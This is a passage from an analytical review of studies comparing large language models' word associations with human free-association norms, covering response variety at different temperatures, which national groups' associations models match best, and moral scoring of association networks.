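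Abramski and colleagues checked their networks against a well-known effect in psychology. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "doctrine". The researchers simulated this with 50 such target words by spreading activation from the first word through each network, and more of it reached "nurse" from "doctor". This activation correlated with human reaction times at −0.63 in the human network and between −0.61 and −0.66 in the models' networks. Haiku's network had the strongest correlation, although it lacked 84 per cent of the human links. The check therefore confirms that the networks contain the obvious connections, but it can't detect the loss of less common ones.

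Xiao and colleagues found a similar contrast. GPT-4o's network predicted people's judgements of how similar two words are about as well as the human network did. But GPT-4o's list of the 100 words that came up most often across all cues shared 54 words with the human list, and Llama's shared 43. "Water" and "money" were prominent for people and both models, while "sex" was more prominent for people and "computer" for the models.

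The choice of measure can also exaggerate a difference. Xiao and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution substitutes for another and is zero for a perfect match. It averaged 11.09 for GPT-4o and 12.46 for Llama. But the divergence is infinite whenever people gave a response that the model never produced, so the averages must depend on how the calculation handles those missing responses. They are more useful for ranking the two models than for judging how far either is from people.

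### The Slovene studies

Two studies of Slovene show how much models have changed. The first, *How Human-Like are Word Associations in Generative Models?* (Brglez, Vintar and Žagar, 2024), used older models from the T5 family, which can't follow instructions as a chatbot can. The researchers trained them on most of the Slovene or English norms and tested them on the remaining cues.

They also measured how well people agree with one another, which many studies omit. They split the human responses to each cue into two lists, assigning them alternately, and treated one list as a prediction of the other. In Slovene, 24 per cent of the responses in one human list also appeared in the other, compared with 5 per cent for the better model. In English, the figures were 46 per cent for people and 13 per cent for the model. The human figure is lower in Slovene because only eight to ten people had responded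 to each cue at the time.

The team checked a smaller sample by hand and found that about half of the models' responses had no recognisable connection to the cue, compared with 11 per cent of people's. For example, one model produced "dog" and "whistle" in response to "napisati" (to write). About one in five of another model's responses were made-up words.

Such failures had largely disappeared a year later, when Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, tested three newer models on emotional words. They chose the 20 most positive and 20 most negative cues in the Slovene norms, such as "svoboda" (freedom) and "smrt" (death), and asked each model for three associations with each cue. The overlap with human responses was 23 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 per cent for Llama 3.3, and 14 per cent for GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovene. The researchers note that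 the overlap between people rarely exceeds 40 per cent.

Each model gave three responses to each of 40 cues, so Claude's score amounts to about 28 matches out of 120 and Llama's to 22. A difference of six words is a weak basis for ranking models, and Vintar and Javoršek consider the sample too small for general conclusions.

People responded to the Slovene word "nevaren" (dangerous) with "man" and "dog", while models offered near-synonyms such as "risky" and "hazardous". One person answered "mama" with a grandmother baking strudel. Another answered "resnica" (truth) with "ni plenica" (is no diaper), which rhymes in Slovene and gave the paper its title. The models rarely gave responses like these, and a few of their odd responses seemed to come from other languages. Llama answered "freedom" with "miran", which means "peaceful" in Croatian but is a man's name in Slovene.

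The models also tended to exaggerate how positive or negative a cue was. On a valence scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), human responses to negative cues averaged 0.37, while the models' averages lay between 0.25 and 0.29. For positive cues, people averaged 0.73, Llama and Claude 0.78, and GaMS 0.71. Vintar and Javoršek suspect that antonyms explain part of the difference. People often answer a word with its antonym, which pulls their average towards the middle, and the models almost never did. If so, the models' scores are more extreme because they usually list similar words, more than because they express stronger feelings.

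### Whether a higher temperature restores human variety

Across these studies, models reproduce many of the common human responses but, at ordinary settings, give far fewer distinct responses than people do. This matters for research on culture because the missing responses may be those of minorities. A model that always gives the most popular answer will also look most similar to the population whose members agree most with each other, regardless of what the associations are.

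Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy, and Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether it works. They ran Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B at four temperatures on 490 cues, 100 times each, using the prompt from the LLM World of Words, and analysed only first responses. They collected new data partly because the LLM World of Words doesn't report its temperature and its creators didn't supply it on request. It is therefore unknown how much the temperature contributed to Llama's large vocabulary in that dataset.

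Rodriguez and colleagues measured variety and typicality separately. For typicality, they took a response's association strength in the human norms, subtracted the average strength of the different human responses to that cue, and divided by the standard deviation. A response as popular as the average human response scores about zero. Rare responses, and those that nobody gave, score below zero. The table gives the average over all runs.

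| Source | Temperature | Different responses per cue | Different responses over all cues | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 9,175 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 3,801 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 9,749 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 2,202 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 6,996 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 576 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 1,020 | 2.47 |

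None of the models matched people on both measures at once, as a human-like model would. A model with typicality above 1.67 repeats popular answers more than a real group would, so a higher score isn't an improvement. In response to "beach", 47 per cent of people said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave that answer in 49 per cent of its runs and Qwen in all of its runs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen behaves like a single prototypical person. They connect this with its size, but the three models come from different companies and differ in more than size.

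For Mistral and Llama, a higher temperature made responses more varied but less typical. Llama's typicality fell from 1.81 at a temperature of 1 to 1.41 at 1.5, so it must pass the human value somewhere in between. But even at 1.5, Llama gave 16.5 different responses per cue, less than half the human number.

Mistral's results suggest that much of the added variety is noise. At a temperature of 2, it gave fewer different responses per cue than people did, but more different words across all 490 cues. People give the same words, such as "money" and "water", in response to many different cues. Mistral's additional words were more often specific to one cue, which is likely if many of them were accidents.

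A high temperature makes such accidents likely. If the invented model with three responses to "money" also had 100,000 irrelevant tokens with a combined probability of 0.001, one of them would appear about once in 1,000 runs at a temperature of 1. At 2.1, they would appear in about nine runs in ten, because a higher temperature raises very small probabilities by the largest factor and there are so many of these tokens. Real models distribute their probabilities less evenly, and software can exclude the least likely tokens, so Llama at 2.1 produced far fewer irrelevant words than this. But raising the temperature has the same effect on an unusual human association as on a meaningless word with the same probability.

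Evidence from the LLM World of Words supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Ma compared the human network with those of the same three models, using words about personality, stereotypes and morality. Fewer than half of the words were common to the human and model networks. The human network was the best at predicting people's ratings of words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness, and Llama's was the worst. Llama also gave by far the largest number of distinct responses in the full collection, so its larger vocabulary didn't make its associations more like people's.

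Some features of the responses hardly depend on temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues found that both people and models tend to answer rare cues with more common words, and abstract cues with more concrete ones. On average, human responses were about as common in ordinary text as their cues, while Mistral's were 1.6 times as common, Llama's 2.6 times and Qwen's 4.7 times. The calculation counts each different response once, however often it occurred, so the many rare words that only one person gave lower the human average. The difference therefore needn't mean that models are especially biased towards common words. Overall, people and models differed even less in concreteness, although people moved further towards concrete words when the cue was abstract.

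Raising the temperature can therefore make a model's counts look more human without making its associations more human, though for Qwen even the counts barely moved closer to human ones. A more convincing test would compare the new words that appear at a high temperature with the responses of a second group of people, since two human samples also differ in their rare responses. If the model's new words matched the second group's responses about as often as the first group's rare words do, the higher temperature would have recovered human variety.

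### No measurements for models released in 2026

No published study appears to have given a free-association test to a model released in 2026. In November of that year, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) still relied on the three models in the LLM World of Words. Zhang and Ma tested more recent models, such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, but only in their other experiments, where the models answered questions as simulated individuals.

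Those experiments suggest that models' responses still vary little. In one task, the best strategy is to always choose the more likely outcome. About 30 per cent of people did this, compared with all of the simulated individuals. In another, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine in an invented scenario, but Gemma 4 refused it 0.2 per cent of the time. Choosing between a few options differs from naming any word that comes to mind, so these results can't replace an association test, but they make it unsafe to assume that a more capable model will give more varied associations. Qwen, the largest of the three models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, was also the least varied.

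## Which populations' associations models match best

Models tend to give the most popular human responses, which vary between populations. Dai and colleagues compared two models with four groups: Americans, Britons, Oceanians (Australians and New Zealanders) and mainland Chinese. Both models matched the Americans best and the Chinese worst. Some features of the comparison would favour the American group whatever the models had learned, so this result is not clear evidence of an American outlook.

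### Scoring two models against four groups

The three English-speaking groups come from SWOW-EN and the Chinese group from SWOW-ZH. To find cues that both datasets contain, the researchers used the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, which lists how different languages express the same basic meanings. This left 881 cues in 22 categories, including "animals", "food and drink", "law" and "religion and belief".

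The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each cue, the researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "When [cue] is mentioned, people often think of the following words:" in English or Chinese. They then scored each candidate response by how likely the model was to continue with it.

Suppose that a candidate word *a* consists of *t* tokens. As the model continues the sentence for a few tokens, the researchers place the candidate at each position where it fits, average the probabilities of its tokens there, and keep the highest average:

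*P*(*a*) = max over *m* of (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ) / *t*

Here *m* is the starting position, *p*₁ is the probability of the word's first token at that position, *p*₂ is the probability of its second token at the next position, and so on. Trying several positions keeps a model from losing credit for starting with a filler such as "I think".

For example, suppose that "steeple" consists of two tokens, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50 at the first two positions, for an average of 0.30. If the same tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04 one position later, the average there is 0.03, and the word's score is the higher average, 0.30. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.50, the usual way to find the probability that the model will produce the whole word, gives only 0.05. The formula can therefore rank a long word with a predictable ending above a one-token word that the model is more likely to produce.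 English and Chinese words split into tokens differently, so the effect may not be equal in both languages.

The researchers next rank the candidates by score and check which human responses appear in the model's top K. Ordinary recall is the share of human responses that the model recovers. Position-weighted recall gives more credit for common responses. The most frequent human response has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on:

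weighted recall at K = (sum of 1/*i* for the human responses in the model's top K) / (sum of 1/*i* for all the human responses)

Here *i* is a response's rank in the human list. If people gave four responses to a cue and the model recovers the 1st and 3rd, recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and weighted recall is (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 0.64. Recovering the 2nd and 4th instead would give the same recall but a weighted recall of 0.36.

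The human lists contain about 14 words per cue on average, so even a perfect model could score only about 56 per cent with three guesses (K = 3), but it could reach 100 per cent with 20 (K = 20). The table gives the weighted recall of the untuned models in per cent, next to the average number of people who contributed to each human list.

| Group | People per cue | Llama, K = 3 | Llama, K = 20 | Qwen, K = 3 | Qwen, K = 20 |
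|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 12.37 | 42.54 | 15.22 | 35.90 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 10.69 | 35.92 | 12.43 | 29.97 |
| Oceania | 8 | 9.53 | 33.67 | 11.87 | 28.41 |
| China | 37 | 7.31 | 24.01 | 8.61 | 24.11 |

The order is the same for both models and also holds at K = 5 and K = 10. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards American culture.

### The American lead over Britain and Oceania

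Among the three English-speaking groups, the scores rise with the number of participants. This could be a coincidence, but small groups give less predictable lists. If 10 per cent of a population would answer a cue with a certain word, the chance that nobody gives it is about 0.2 per cent in a sample of 59 and 39 per cent in a sample of nine. When the word is missing, one participant's personal association may take its place in the list.

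The researchers shortened every group's list to the length of the shortest, so that each group had the same number of words to recover, but this doesn't solve the problem. The American list keeps only the 14 or so most popular words of a much longer list, while the British and Oceanian lists keep many words that only one person gave. Those words are all tied, so the ranking within the smaller lists is partly arbitrary, yet the word that happens to come first carries almost a third of the total weight.

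For example, the American and Oceanian lists for "red" both contain "blue", "rose" and "blood", but the American list also includes "lipstick", while the Oceanian list includes "camera", "Scotland" and "Jamie". A model's failure to predict "Jamie" isn't evidence of a preference for American culture. The contrast between British anger and Australian bureaucracy calls for the same caution, since one or two people may account for either response in groups this small.

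A fairer comparison would draw nine Americans at random for each cue, build a list from their responses, and repeat this many times. If the American score then fell to the British level, the American lead would have come from its larger sample.

Research on the language itself provides better evidence for an American advantage over Britain. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings or different words for the same thing. They also built a tool that classifies a text as American or British by comparing how often its phrases appear in American and British books. The tool correctly classified 93 per cent of a test set of news passages.

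By this measure, between 72 and 80 per cent of the text in each of six large training collections was closer to American English. American forms also made up 76 per cent of the matched words in 21 datasets that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers then gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. All ten assigned a lower probability to the British version. When asked questions in neutral English, models from six countries gave answers that the tool classified as American 66 to 79 per cent of the time. Asking for British English reduced GPT-4o's share of American answers from 79 to 45 per cent on one set of questions, but a small model from a British company only went from 74 to 70.

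This supports the order that Dai and colleagues found and suggests a cause, because a model that has read more American text should predict American associations better. But the support is indirect, since people who write "pavement" and people who write "sidewalk" may associate the same ideas with it. Spelling alone can't explain the result for associations, because the data seem to use American spelling for everyone. The British and Oceanian lists for "red", for example, both contain "color". Nayeem and Rafiei give no separate figures for Australia or New Zealand, and the gap between Britain and Oceania in the association scores is small enough to be due to chance.

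### Why China comes last

Sample size can't explain China's position. The Chinese lists come from four times as many people per cue as the British ones, which should have made them easier to predict. Other differences between the English and Chinese tests might explain it.

One is the translation of the cues. Where the dictionary series offered several words for a meaning, the researchers kept only the first. A single translation often has fewer meanings than the English cue, or different ones. "Light" appears among the words for the physical world, but an English speaker may take it to mean "not heavy", which the Chinese word 光 (light from the sun or a lamp) doesn't mean. "Second" appears under quantity, but an English speaker may think of minutes and hours.

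*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends checking such cases by translating each word into the other language and back, and keeping those that return unchanged. This would remove some poor pairs, but "light" would probably pass, since 光 translates back to "light".

A poor translation can make the test harder in one language than in the other. It doesn't directly lower the Chinese score, because the researchers compare a model's responses to a Chinese cue with Chinese people's responses to the same cue. The cleaning rules may also make one test harder. The researchers removed English responses of more than one word but kept Chinese responses of up to four characters, which is long enough for a traditional idiom. An exact idiom may be harder for a model to produce than a single common word.

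The language of the prompt might also matter. Dai and colleagues tested this by translating the Chinese material into English and prompting the models in English. This lowered the scores, whereas it should have raised them if Chinese prompts had been holding the models back.

| Chinese norms | Llama, K = 3 | Llama, K = 20 | Qwen, K = 3 | Qwen, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts and words | 7.31 | 24.01 | 8.61 | 24.11 |
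| Translated into English | 5.51 | 23.75 | 5.55 | 15.26 |

The researchers take this as a sign that the gap between the groups comes from culture and not from language. The test makes it unlikely that Chinese prompts caused the low scores, but it doesn't establish that culture did, because translation adds its own errors. A Chinese response may be translated into a slightly wrong English word, and the model then gets no credit for giving the better one. Qwen also lost more than a third of its score at K = 20 when the language changed and the population didn't, so language clearly matters for at least one of the models. A useful control would be to translate the American responses into Chinese. If the American scores dropped as far, translation would be the more likely cause.

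The wording of the prompt matters even more. In another condition, the researchers told the model that it was a person from a given culture doing a word-association task and should answer directly. Llama's score on the American norms at K = 20 rose from 42.54 to 60.95. If Llama already answered as an American by default, telling it to do so should have changed little. Much of the increase probably came from explaining the task. If so, the original scores partly measure how well each model understood an unfinished sentence.

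The same prompt also changed the order of the groups for Qwen. Its score on the Chinese norms rose from 24.11 to 42.81, which put China behind the United States (50.65) but ahead of Britain (39.86) and Oceania (37.60). A longer prompt, which also asked the model to consider how the culture differed from the others, moved China back to last place. Llama kept the original order with both prompts.

Dai and colleagues also repeated their analysis with discounted cumulative gain, a measure from search engine research that gives credit for each human response the model finds, and more if the model ranks it near the top. They report that the two measures agree, but their figures for untuned Qwen don't support this. At K = 20, China scores 1.58, the United States 1.51, and Britain and Oceania 1.20 each. However, the published table seems to contain mistakes. Llama's British score falls from 1.35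 to 0.68 as K rises from 10 to 20, although discounted cumulative gain can't fall as K rises. Qwen's untuned figures are also almost identical to those of a different model trained on survey data, while the two models' main results differ clearly. The table is therefore too unreliable to confirm or overturn the original order.

### Two models that trade places

Liu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models before training them further on associations. They held back about a tenth of the American and Chinese cues for testing (over 1,000 English words and about 1,000 Chinese ones). The prompt, in the language of the cue, asked for a comprehensive list of associated words, whereas the human task asked for the first words that come to mind.

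They measure precision at K, which they describe as the overlap between the model's top K responses and the K most frequent human ones. Only exact matches count. The table gives precision at 5.

| Norms | Llama | Qwen | Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.754 | 0.633 | +0.121 |
| Chinese | 0.260 | 0.481 | −0.221 |

The absolute scores look high for such a strict rule, since Llama would have to name almost four of the five most popular American responses to each cue. The scores also fall as K grows, to 0.295 for Llama on the American norms at K = 40. Both results would be less surprising if any human response counted as a match, as in the study by Xiang and colleagues. But the comparison between the models doesn't depend on this, because the same rule applies to both.

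Llama and Qwen both score higher on the American norms than on the Chinese ones. This doesn't show that both lean towards America, because the tests use different cues in different languages and the Chinese one may be harder. Comparing the models on the same test avoids this problem. Llama scores 0.12 higher than Qwen on the American norms and 0.22 lower on the Chinese ones, and the same reversal appears at K = 10 and K = 40. If the Chinese norms were harder for any model, because of idioms or the number of participants, for example, both scores should be lower. If one model were better at word association in general, it should lead on both sets of norms. Neither explains why each model leads on one set.

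Dai and colleagues' results only weakly support this crossover. Llama leads Qwen on the American norms and trails it on the Chinese ones at K = 20 (by 6.6 and 0.1 points) and at K = 5 (by 0.5 and 0.6). But Qwen leads on both sets of norms at K = 3, and Llama leads on both at K = 10. Their breakdown by topic fits the crossover better. For words about values and about thinking, they report that Qwen is closer to the Chinese responses and Llama is closer to those of English speakers. However, they tested on only 30 per cent of the cues, which leaves about 13 words for values and 11 for thinking.

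The two studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to know why the crossover is large in one and almost absent in the other. Liu and colleagues had instruction-following models generate their own words, while Dai and colleagues used base models and scored candidates. An instruction-following Qwen that understands a Chinese request could gain a good deal from answering it freely.

### A Chinese outlook or better Chinese

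The crossover rules out explanations that affect both models equally, but the models may also differ in how well they know each language. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher English scores to stronger English ability and Qwen's lead in Chinese to stronger Chinese ability. A model with a limited Chinese vocabulary would miss many common responses even if it had no preference for any culture. If Llama knows English better and Qwen knows Chinese better, that difference alone would produce the crossover.

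Some failures would lower a model's score without involving culture. A model that answers a Chinese cue in English gets no credit under exact matching, even if its answer is a perfect translation of the most popular Chinese response. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) found in preliminary tests for *Multilingual != Multicultural* that some earlier Llama models tended to answer in English whatever the language of the question.

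Another task used by Liu and colleagues helps to separate the explanations. They gave the models a list of human responses to a cue, in random order, and asked for a ranking from most to least strongly associated, so the models didn't have to come up with any words themselves. Qwen's rankings were closer to the human ones on both sets of norms, so Llama no longer had an advantage on the American norms. The average correlations were 0.292 for Qwen and 0.241 for Llama on American responses, and 0.291 and 0.211 on Chinese ones.

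This suggests that much of the crossover comes from producing words in a language, which depends on vocabulary more directly than ranking does. But ranking is also a poor measure of cultural leaning. The instructions ask the model to compare the words step by step, and Qwen may be better at that. Many of the human ranks are also close to arbitrary. In one example for "dislike", "orange" is second in the human order and "boss" is eighth. Qwen's lead is still slightly larger in Chinese (0.080) than in English (0.051), so there may still be a small difference in leaning.

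A model that is more skilled in a language doesn't always match the values of that language's speakers more closely. Rystrøm and colleagues measured the two separately in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They measured skill with standard language benchmarks. To measure the match in values, they asked each model to imagine a survey of random people on topics such as work, family and religion, without naming a country. They compared the share of imagined people in favour of each position with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

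Among Google's Gemma models, which range from 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with better language skills matched the population more closely in all four languages. Among three successive OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched less closely. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones when answering in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

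A model can therefore be good at Dutch without matching Dutch values. But language skill and cultural match did rise together in the Gemma models, which are about as small as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may matter up to a threshold, beyond which other factors matter. If so, skill is an especially plausible explanation for the crossover between Llama and Qwen, but a weaker one for larger models. However, models that answered more consistently also matched the surveys better, and this effect was stronger than that of language skill.

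*MSQA* (2026) provides similar evidence about cultural knowledge. It tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions that its researchers wrote from local sources in 11 language groups. Models that performed well in many languages could still know much less about the cultures of the people who speak them. The questions test factual knowledge and don't measure what a model associates with "family" or "red", but a model that lacks local knowledge will probably miss associations that depend on it.

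Qwen's lower score on the American norms could also come from large amounts of Chinese text changing its English associations, rather than from poor English. *Double Trouble* (2026) examined models trained on English and a second language, and found that the second language could shift an English concept towards one of two opposed words, with the direction depending on the language. If Chinese text affected Qwen in the same way, its associations would really differ from those of a model with equally good English. The paper warns, however, that its contrasts don't assign a score to any language or culture.

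Even such a difference might have a cause other than culture. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), which compares how languages express emotion, points out that collections of text differ in subject, genre and period. If one model were trained on more news and another on more fiction, their associations would differ even if all the writers came from the same country.

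Examining a model's wrong answers could help distinguish weak language skill from a cultural leaning. If a model responds to the Chinese word for "red" with the Chinese words for "danger" and "stop", its Chinese is good enough, but its associations are closer to American ones. If it responds in English, or with a fragment of a word, the problem is its Chinese. Both kinds of answer count as the same failure under precision at 5.

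Researchers could also hold the language constant and vary the population. They might compare a model with Mandarin speakers in China and in Singapore, or with Chinese and American participants who all respond in English, as Ke and De Deyne's students did. If the model matched one group better, its skill in the language couldn't easily explain the difference. The comparison of Americans with Britons already has this advantage, but the British sample is very small.

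### Topics and groups within English

An average score for a country can hide large differences between topics and between groups of people. *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations* (Wulff, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, with the English norms. It found that the match varied by word category and was poor for controversial topics such as religion and nationality. The model also represented men and women unequally.

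The published version is a one-page abstract that omits effect sizes and which sex the model matched better. It also doesn't explain why the model matched people poorly on religion and nationality. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful with these subjects, but people may also disagree about them more than about furniture or fruit. If half the participants associate "religion" with comfort and half with conflict, any single set of responses will match the group less well. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure how well two random halves of the human sample match each other on each topic, then compare the model's match with theirs.

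The unequal match for men and women is easier to investigate than a difference between countries, because both sexes answered the same cues in the same language and the English norms include tens of thousands of each. But women outnumber men, so a researcher would need to compare equal numbers, because groups of very different sizes, such as nine Britons and 59 Americans, make a poor comparison.

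A model's associations with men and women are a separate question from whose responses it matches. Vintar and Javoršek cite an earlier comparison of responses to "woman" and "man". People's answers included "sex" and "beauty" for "woman" and "strong" for "man". Mistral, a French model, gave more stereotyped answers: "makeup", "hair", "fashion" and "beauty" for "woman", and "job", "career", "computer" and "work" for "man".

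People and models share other gender patterns. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* analysed responses from people and from the three models in the LLM World of Words. People and all three models tended to respond to more abstract cues with words that have more masculine associations, although the instructions mentioned neither gender nor abstractness. A model could therefore match men's and women's responses equally well and still reproduce a stereotype that both share.

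## Reading moral and emotional values from association networks

Precision and recall count the responses that a model shares with people, regardless of what those responses express. If some people answer "police" with "safety" and others with "brutality", a model can get the same credit for either word. To find out whether a model's associations lean towards approval or disapproval, researchers also have to score the response words. They usually start with a dictionary of moral words and use the association network to extend its scores to other words.

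### Moral Foundations Theory and its dictionaries

Most of these dictionaries come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong quickly and intuitively, based on five innate concerns. The table follows the description in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021).

| Foundation | Its violation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
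| Care | harm | sympathy, compassion and nurturing |
| Fairness | cheating | rights and justice |
| Loyalty | betrayal | patriotism and "us against them" thinking |
| Authority | subversion | tradition and social order |
| Sanctity | degradation | moral disgust and spiritual concerns about the body |

According to the theory, all five exist in every society, but societies and individuals give them different weights.

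In 2009 the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the first Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words they collected from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. They used it to compare the sermons of Unitarian and Baptist churches. A second version scores 2,041 words on each foundation, with 1 for a virtue, −1 for a vice and 0 for an unrelated word.

Hopp and colleagues object that a few experts may not share the public's moral intuitions, and that a word's moral meaning depends on its context. For their extended dictionary, they recruited 854 Americans who resembled the national population in gender and political affiliation. They asked them to highlight passages in news articles that expressed one of the foundations. Each of the dictionary's 3,270 words was then given a probability for each foundation, based on how often it appeared in passages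 highlighted for that foundation. A word can therefore score highly even if it expresses no moral judgement itself.

Moral words are an uneven guide to people's values, even in English. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which presents a multilingual dataset on moral reasoning about hate speech, cites research that compared people's use of dictionary words with their answers to a moral questionnaire. Whether the two were related, and how strongly, varied by foundation. Instead of the five foundations, Malik, Youk and colleagues based their dictionary on the theory that morality consists of ways of cooperating. It outperformed earlier dictionaries, including the extended one, in most of ten tests.

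### From a share of responses to a whole network

The simplest way to score a cue is to count its moral responses. In *Moral association graph*, Ramezani and Xu (2024) divide the number of responses that appear in the moral dictionary by the total number of responses to the cue. In the invented data for "money", if "greed" is the only response in the dictionary, the score is 9/100, or 0.09. Restricting the dictionary to one foundation gives a separate score for that foundation. Virtues and vices count alike, so the score measures only how relevant morality is to the cue.

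Ramezani and Xu also build a small network for each cue to find out why people moralise it. They link two responses whenever the same person gave both. If someone answers "cigarette" with "wrong", "smell" and "nausea", they link all three. A random walk starts from the moral words and moves along the links, and the words it visits most often suggest reasons for the judgement. For "cigarette", these include "cancer", "stink" and "waste".

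A method that relies on direct responses misses anything further away. If nobody answers "life" with a moral word, its score is zero, even if most of its responses lead to moral words in one more step. Xiang and colleagues therefore spread scores through the whole network, once for the human associations and once for those they had sampled from Llama. They repeat this calculation until the scores stop changing:

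*F*(*t*+1) = α*S* *F*(*t*) + (1 − α)*F*(0)

*F*(0) is a table of starting scores, or seeds, with one row for each of the 12,216 cues and one column for each foundation. The 626 cues that also appear in the second version of the dictionary start with the dictionary's values of 1, −1 or 0, and every other cue starts with zeros. *F*(*t*) is the same table after *t* rounds.

*S* contains the strengths of the links between words, adjusted for how well connected each word is. The adjusted strength of a link between two words is *W*/√(*d*₁*d*₂), where *W* is its original strength and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the total strengths of each word's links. Without this adjustment, a word with very many links, such as "money", would dominate its neighbours' scores. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of a word's new score comes from its neighbours rather than its seed.

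Suppose a network contains only the chain "mother", "birth", "life", with two links of equal strength. "Mother" has a seed of 1 for care, and the other words start at 0. "Birth" has two links and its neighbours have one each, so the adjusted strength of each link is 1/√2, or 0.71. If α is 0.75, each word receives 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.53 of each neighbour's score in every round, and "mother" also receives 0.25 from its seed.

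| Round | mother | birth | life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Final | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The scores swing back and forth before they settle. "Life" ends with a positive score for care, although "life" has no direct link to "mother". Xiang and colleagues skip the rounds and calculate the final scores with a single formula, (*I* − α*S*)⁻¹*F*(0), where *I* is the identity matrix. The formula leaves out the factor 1 − α, so every score in the example would be four times as large, but the words would rank in the same order.

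The choice of α can change that order. In the example, an α of 0.9 gives final scores of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.21, so "birth" overtakes "mother", the only word with a seed. Xiang and colleagues used 0.75 for the human network and 0.9 for Llama's, the values that best predicted the ratings of 277 words they had set aside, though an appendix to their paper gives the two the other way round. They suggest that Llama's network needs more spreading because it has fewer links. Since the two values differ, some differences between the human and Llama scores could come from α rather than the associations.

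The adjustment for well-connected words can also affect the results. Abramski and colleagues, who measure bias by spreading activation through association networks, warn that two common ways of making this kind of adjustment might produce different results.

### How well the scores predict moral ratings

Xiang and colleagues subtracted the seeds from their scores, so that a seeded word's score included only what the rest of the network passed to it. They then compared the scores with the extended dictionary. The table shows the correlation for each foundation, alongside Ramezani and Xu's results for the method that counts direct responses.

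| Foundation | Direct responses, people | Whole network, people | Whole network, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sanctity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The first column uses the figures that Ramezani and Xu published. The later paper interchanges their loyalty and authority results, so counting direct responses appears to outperform using the whole human network on both foundations. With the original figures, it does so only for authority.

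The improvement in correlation from 0.20 to 0.28 may not come from a fair comparison. Ramezani and Xu predicted the probability that a word occurs in text about a foundation, which can't be negative. Xiang and colleagues describe the ratings they predicted as running from −1 for vice to 1 for virtue. If the two studies used different columns of the extended dictionary, Ramezani and Xu predicted moral relevance while Xiang and colleagues predicted approval, so their correlations aren't directly comparable.

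Either way, the correlations are low. If the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.28 means that the method puts two randomly chosen ratings in the right order about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For care, the best foundation, this rises to about 66 per cent. Because many of the errors cancel out in an average, such scores can support a statement about the average of hundreds of words, but not a conclusion about how people or a model judge any single word.

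Some of the error comes from the extended dictionary, which derives its ratings from news passages. A neutral word that often appears in crime reports may therefore seem more morally relevant than it is. Even a perfect measure of people's moral associations would disagree with the dictionary on such words.

This may also explain why, surprisingly, the network built from Llama's responses predicts people's ratings slightly better than the one built from people's own responses. The table shows this advantage for every foundation except care. Xiang and colleagues suspect that it arises because the dictionary and the model both derive from text, while human associations also draw on the senses and personal experience.

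Ramezani and colleagues provide some evidence that appearing near moral words differs from having a moral meaning. They estimated the moral associations of thousands of concepts over 150 years of American texts, and separately measured how often each concept occurred near moral words. The two measures correlated at 0.53 overall, but close to zero for diseases and named politicians. "Cigarettes", for example, might appear alongside "law" and "regulation" before most people considered smoking wrong. The researchers had to estimate the historical associations from text too, so the two measures were not fully independent.

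Llama's lead could have simpler explanations. The overall difference of 0.01 is small enough that it could be due to chance, although the gaps for sanctity and authority are larger. Llama's associations may also reflect a word's moral meaning more consistently. People often respond to "prejudice" with "pride", which gives little indication of whether prejudice is wrong, while Llama responds with "bias", "racism" and "discrimination". A researcher could test the text explanation by asking people to rate the same words without any news articles. If the human network then predicted the ratings better than Llama's, the original result would reflect the dictionary more than the model.

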